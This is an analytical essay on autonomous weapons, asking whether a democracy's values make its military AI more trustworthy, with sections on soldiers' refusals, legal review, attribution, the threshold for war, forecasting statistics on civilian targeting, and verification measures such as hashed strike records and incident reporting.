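During the My Lai massacre in 1968, an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between American troops and a group of villagers. He told his crew to fire on the troops if they attacked, and got about a dozen people out. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order. Soldiers can refuse orders under both democratic and authoritarian governments, but most of the soldiers at My Lai did not refuse, and Xu's refusal didn't prevent the killings in Beijing.

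A machine refuses only what its makers or owners have taught it to refuse, but it doesn't panic at a checkpoint or take revenge for a dead friend. *Killer drones* (Sauer and Schörnig, 2012) reports the argument that robots with no instinct for self-preservation might obey the law better than exhausted soldiers do. It also reports critics' reply that nobody can write rules as disputed as proportionality into computer code. That reply is weaker now, because modern AI can follow instructions in ordinary language and take account of context, although other people still choose the limits that even a very capable machine applies.

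Autonomy therefore moves control from soldiers to the people who command and program the weapons. Fewer soldiers can then defy their government, whether by killing civilians it wants spared or by refusing to kill civilians it wants dead. Chae found a similar pattern in civil wars, where stronger armies were more dangerous in autocracies but not in democracies. This is a decent argument that a government's values could matter more with autonomous weapons than they did before. But it would justify trust only if the government still wanted restraint when the war was going badly.

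### Time for legal review

Additional Protocol I requires its members to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. Before anyone activates an autonomous weapon, lawyers must also do much of the work that they now do for each strike. They have the advantage of weeks to do this instead of minutes, but they must approve a type of target and an area without knowing exactly who will be there.

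Legality is also only part of a targeting decision. Summers explains that, in British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might anger a country whose help is essential to a peace settlement, or lose the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence. No fixed rule settles such questions. A long argument of this kind led Israel to choose a smaller bomb in 2003, which let Hamas's leaders escape. A weapon that attacks within seconds of finding its target leaves no time for such an argument.

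A commander could keep the power to stop an attack, but Sauer and Schörnig expected speed to erode this safeguard. In their account, people first operate the machines, then supervise several at once, and are finally removed because waiting for a human decision is a military disadvantage. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* raises the related worry that deterrence depends on a human ability to imagine what comes next.

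### Tracing an attack and answering it

Fear of retaliation restrains a state only if the victim can tell who attacked. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit two Saudi oil plants. The Houthis in Yemen claimed responsibility, the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and United Nations experts later concluded that the Houthis were unlikely to have launched the attack. Saudi Arabia never openly retaliated. Autonomous drones could make attackers even harder to identify, since they need no radio link that leads back to an operator and many use parts that anyone can buy.

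Even when the attacker is obvious, there may be nobody to retaliate against on the battlefield. Wallace suggested that democracies treat prisoners well partly to protect their own captured soldiers. An army of machines has no soldiers to be captured, so its government would have less of that incentive to treat enemy soldiers well. Sauer and Schörnig warn that an opponent who can't reach the other side's soldiers may turn to terrorism in that side's home country, and they ask whether a drone pilot driving home in civilian clothes is a lawful target.

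### What happens when voters lose fewer soldiers

In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that citizens who have to fight and pay for wars will be "very cautious" about starting them. Many scholars have used this idea to explain why democracies rarely fight one another. Sauer and Schörnig point out that cautious citizens weigh what they could lose, so they may accept more wars if they expect to lose less. Sauer and Schörnig call this an antinomy, meaning that the same democratic interests and norms can lead to peaceful or warlike behavior.

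In their account, unmanned weapons appeal to democracies because they seem cheap, they keep soldiers out of danger, and their precision seems to make it easier to obey the laws of war. During NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia, for example, pilots flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombs less accurate. A drone can fly lower and wait for hours because it has no crew to put at risk.

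Sauer and Schörnig think these benefits may not last. Rivals can copy the technology without paying to invent it, which encourages an arms race. A single large American drone could need as many as 170 people to operate it, repair it and process its images. Sauer and Schörnig also argue that removing soldiers from danger lowers the threshold for using force. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not need authorization from Congress, partly because no American ground troops were involved.

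Sauer and Schörnig's evidence that drones have a special appeal for democracies is thin. They found that 24 of the 34 countries with medium or heavy drones in 2011 were democracies, or 71 percent. But more than half of all countries were democracies by the same standard, and democracies tend to be richer. A 2022 study by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann also weakens the claim. It found that autocracies had become more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones after China began exporting them in about 2011. Sauer and Schörnig also belong to a group that campaigns for arms control on military robots, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

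The evidence on the threshold for using force is better. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 American strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under President George W. Bush and 563, mostly by drones, under President Obama. Rudolf argues in *Killing by Drones* that the United States killed people in Yemen because drones made it easy, and that it would have been unlikely to send teams to capture or kill them otherwise. He may be right about many of these killings, but the alternative to a drone was sometimes another weapon. In December 2009 the United States attacked a camp in southern Yemen with cruise missiles carrying cluster munitions, killing more than 40 civilians.

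Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010–11 were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. He thought better training for drone crews could reduce the harm.

Downes's theory of desperation gives some reason for hope, because a state that loses machines instead of soldiers should feel less pressure to attack civilians. Autonomous weapons might also produce more quick victories like those over Iraq, which Downes thinks made restraint easier.

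But leaders also become desperate because they are losing, and fighting with robots doesn't change that. In a long war between equal sides, the side that builds more robots has an advantage, so the factories where civilians work and the power stations they depend on become more tempting targets.

Autonomous weapons could also reduce the deaths in each war but raise the total by making wars more frequent. Suppose a government fights two wars in a decade and kills 1,000 civilians in each. With autonomous weapons, it kills only 500 per war but fights five wars because its voters no longer object. The total rises from 2,000 to 2,500, yet a dataset that treats each war as a separate case would show a large improvement. Elke Schwarz raises the same concern in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs. She argues that people should ask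 whether current choices are leading to a more violent future, not only how to make weapons comply with the law.

### How much should regime type change a forecast?

*Civilized Barbarism*, which uses Downes's data, reports that 30.6 percent of 173 participants in interstate wars between 1816 and 2003 targeted civilians. Without further information, a forecaster should therefore estimate about a 31 percent chance that a state will target civilians in its next war against another state.

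This table shows what regime type could add if a third of those participants were democracies. The rates are hypothetical, chosen to keep the overall rate at about 31 percent.

| Assumption | Democracies that target civilians | Autocracies that target civilians | Fall in forecast error from knowing regime type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 31% | 31% | None |
| Moderate democratic advantage | 20% | 36% | 3% |
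| Large democratic advantage | 10% | 41% | 10% |

The last column uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the state targeted civilians and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 31 percent scores 0.48 when the state targets civilians and 0.10 when it doesn't, which averages about 0.213 across all cases. With a moderate democratic advantage, forecasting 20 percent for democracies and 36 percent for autocracies lowers the average to 0.207.

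The published results leave room for democracies to have a moderate advantage, but probably not a much larger one. If the true gap were 16 points, a comparison of 173 independent cases would miss it about a third of the time, so studies that found no gap don't rule it out. They would almost certainly have detected a gap of 31 points. The true gap may also be zero or favor autocracies, as some of Downes's results do.

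The moderate case can also be used to test the claim that a democracy will be more restrained than its rival. If a democracy and an autocracy fought 100 wars, and each side's conduct were independent of the other's, only the autocracy would target civilians in 29 of them and only the democracy would in 13. In the other 58, both would target civilians or neither would. The democracy is therefore more than twice as likely as the autocracy to be the more restrained side, but most wars would show no difference. Real enemies tend to behave alike, which makes ties even more common.

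The type of war is more informative. *Civilized Barbarism* found that 75.6 percent of 193 participants in colonial wars targeted civilians. Across colonial and interstate wars combined, the rate is 54 percent, and knowing which type of war each state is fighting cuts the forecast error by about a fifth. The published figures show a gain this large only because the pool contains many wars of both types.

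Colonial wars are now rare, but states still fight guerrillas abroad. Suppose such a war carries the same 75.6 percent risk that a state will target civilians, or odds of about 3.1 to 1. In the moderate case, a democracy's odds of targeting civilians are 0.25 and the average state's are 0.44, so being a democracy multiplies the odds by about 0.57. For a democracy fighting guerrillas, this gives odds of 1.76, or a 64 percent chance. An autocracy in an ordinary interstate war has a 36 percent chance, so the forecaster should worry much more about the democracy in the guerrilla war.

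A small difference can still be worth acting on when many lives depend on it. If the moderate case is right, someone choosing which of two states to arm, knowing only that one is a democracy, should prefer the democracy. In practice, outsiders usually know much more, such as whether a state wants its neighbor's land. None of these figures include collateral harm.

### Can democracies correct their mistakes?

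Supporters of democracy can fairly reply to these statistics that a free press, independent courts and elections make democracies better at discovering and stopping any crimes they commit in war. Bales and Mutschler cite the same institutions to explain how democracies use precision weapons.

The press does expose abuses, but it usually needs a witness. Americans learned about My Lai because Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier, wrote to Congress after hearing about it from men who had been there. In January 2004 another soldier, Joseph Darby, gave investigators the photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Six intelligence officers described Lavender to a journalist. Autonomous weapons may reduce the number of people who see an attack and can report it. Software could record an attack more accurately than any witness remembers it, but the government would decide who sees the record.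 The Pentagon's handling of its Minab report suggests that even a democracy may withhold such evidence for a long time.

Courts have a mixed record of restraining governments. In 2005 Israel's Supreme Court banned the army's practice of making Palestinian civilians help with arrests, which put them in the line of fire. In June 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that Britain had acted unlawfully in licensing arms sales to Saudi Arabia without properly assessing whether past strikes in Yemen had broken the laws of war. A year later the government did the assessment, called the possible violations "isolated incidents" and resumed granting licences. The court could only make ministers justify the sales, though few autocracies have courts that would do even that.

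Correcting mistakes afterward works less well the more attacks happen before anyone notices the problem. If 1 percent of the entries on a target list are wrong and it takes a week to find out, an air force that strikes 20 targets a day will have hit one or two wrong targets by then. At the pace of the American campaign in Iran, about 340 targets a day, it will have hit about 24.

A software update could correct the same fault in every autonomous weapon at once, while an army can take months to retrain its soldiers. A democracy that learned of a fault quickly and wanted to fix it could therefore do so faster than in the past. This is a reason to prefer open societies, but it applies only after somebody has found the error, and an open society can still have a secretive defense ministry.

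### Checking instead of trusting

Rivals have limited dangerous weapons without trusting each other's values. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect than missiles, but some measures can make a government's promises about them easier to check.

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way for investigators to check that a state has not altered its record of an attack. For every attack, the state would keep a sealed record of what the sensors showed and what the operator did. It would run the record through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The state would give an international body only the code, which reveals nothing about the attack. If investigators later asked about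 a suspicious strike, the state would hand over the record, and they would check that it still produced the same code.

A record of each attack could show whether an operator approved it and how long the decision took, which wreckage can't. It would not show whether the operator had thought about the target. A state could also enter false data from the start, leave some attacks out, or refuse to let others inspect the record. Other governments would at least see a refusal and could treat it as a warning.

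In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author discuss steps their countries could take on acceptable uses of military AI. Rivals can agree on such steps without sharing a view of each other's values, but each needs some way to tell whether the other has taken them.

Published rules of use would give outsiders something specific to check. A government could state how many civilian deaths it will accept for each type of target, how recent its data must be, and whether software may ever select a person. Charles Camosy (2026) bases such a rule on professed values in the *Washington Examiner* article *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, arguing that letting robots kill without human input violates the principles of "our civilization". Moore cited his society's values as a reason to trust its weapons. A prohibition like Camosy's is more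 useful to outsiders, because they can later ask whether the government kept it.

Governments have a fair reason to keep some details secret, since enemies may exploit known limits, but they could share those details with allies or publish them after a delay. In 2013 Obama required "near certainty" that no civilians would die in drone strikes outside war zones. The government released the full policy in 2016, after a lawsuit. President Trump replaced it in 2017, so the version allies had read and were relying on was soon out of date.

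Laws are harder to replace than policies. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to write limits into the defense bill for 2027. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) argues for limits in Britain, where the new government has become more committed to its plans for military AI. The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm program show that a law works only if somebody enforces it, so new limits would probably need an inspector or a court to enforce them.

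Incident reporting would show whether the rules were working. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, and their navies met every year to review incidents, even during some of the worst years of the Cold War. A similar arrangement for autonomous weapons could cover malfunctions and near misses as well as deaths, since states may find it easier to admit a fault that killed nobody.

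However, governments can't be the only ones counting civilian deaths. The American-led coalition against Islamic State has acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars estimates that it killed more than 8,000. Governments can also stop reporting. In 2016 Obama ordered a yearly public count of civilians killed by American strikes outside war zones, including those by the CIA, and Trump revoked the order in 2019.

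Appel and Prorok's results suggest that pressure from allies can work, but allies have recently applied it only half-heartedly. In May 2024 President Biden held back a shipment of large bombs to Israel because it planned to attack the crowded city of Rafah, but most other American weapons kept arriving and Israel attacked anyway. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats because it considered American strikes on them illegal. The US secretary of state denied the report, and the strikes continued.

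AI may give outsiders more influence over some armies, because it depends on chips, cloud computing and data that many countries have to get from abroad. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to another company, so this kind of pressure works better if suppliers act together.

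Allies could also set their conditions before a war. A country that provides satellite images or air bases could insist on seeing strike records and counts of civilian deaths, and withdraw its help if it stopped receiving them. The countries that most need protection will find this hardest. Estonia, for example, relies on American forces to deter Russia, so it can hardly threaten to withhold help from the United States.
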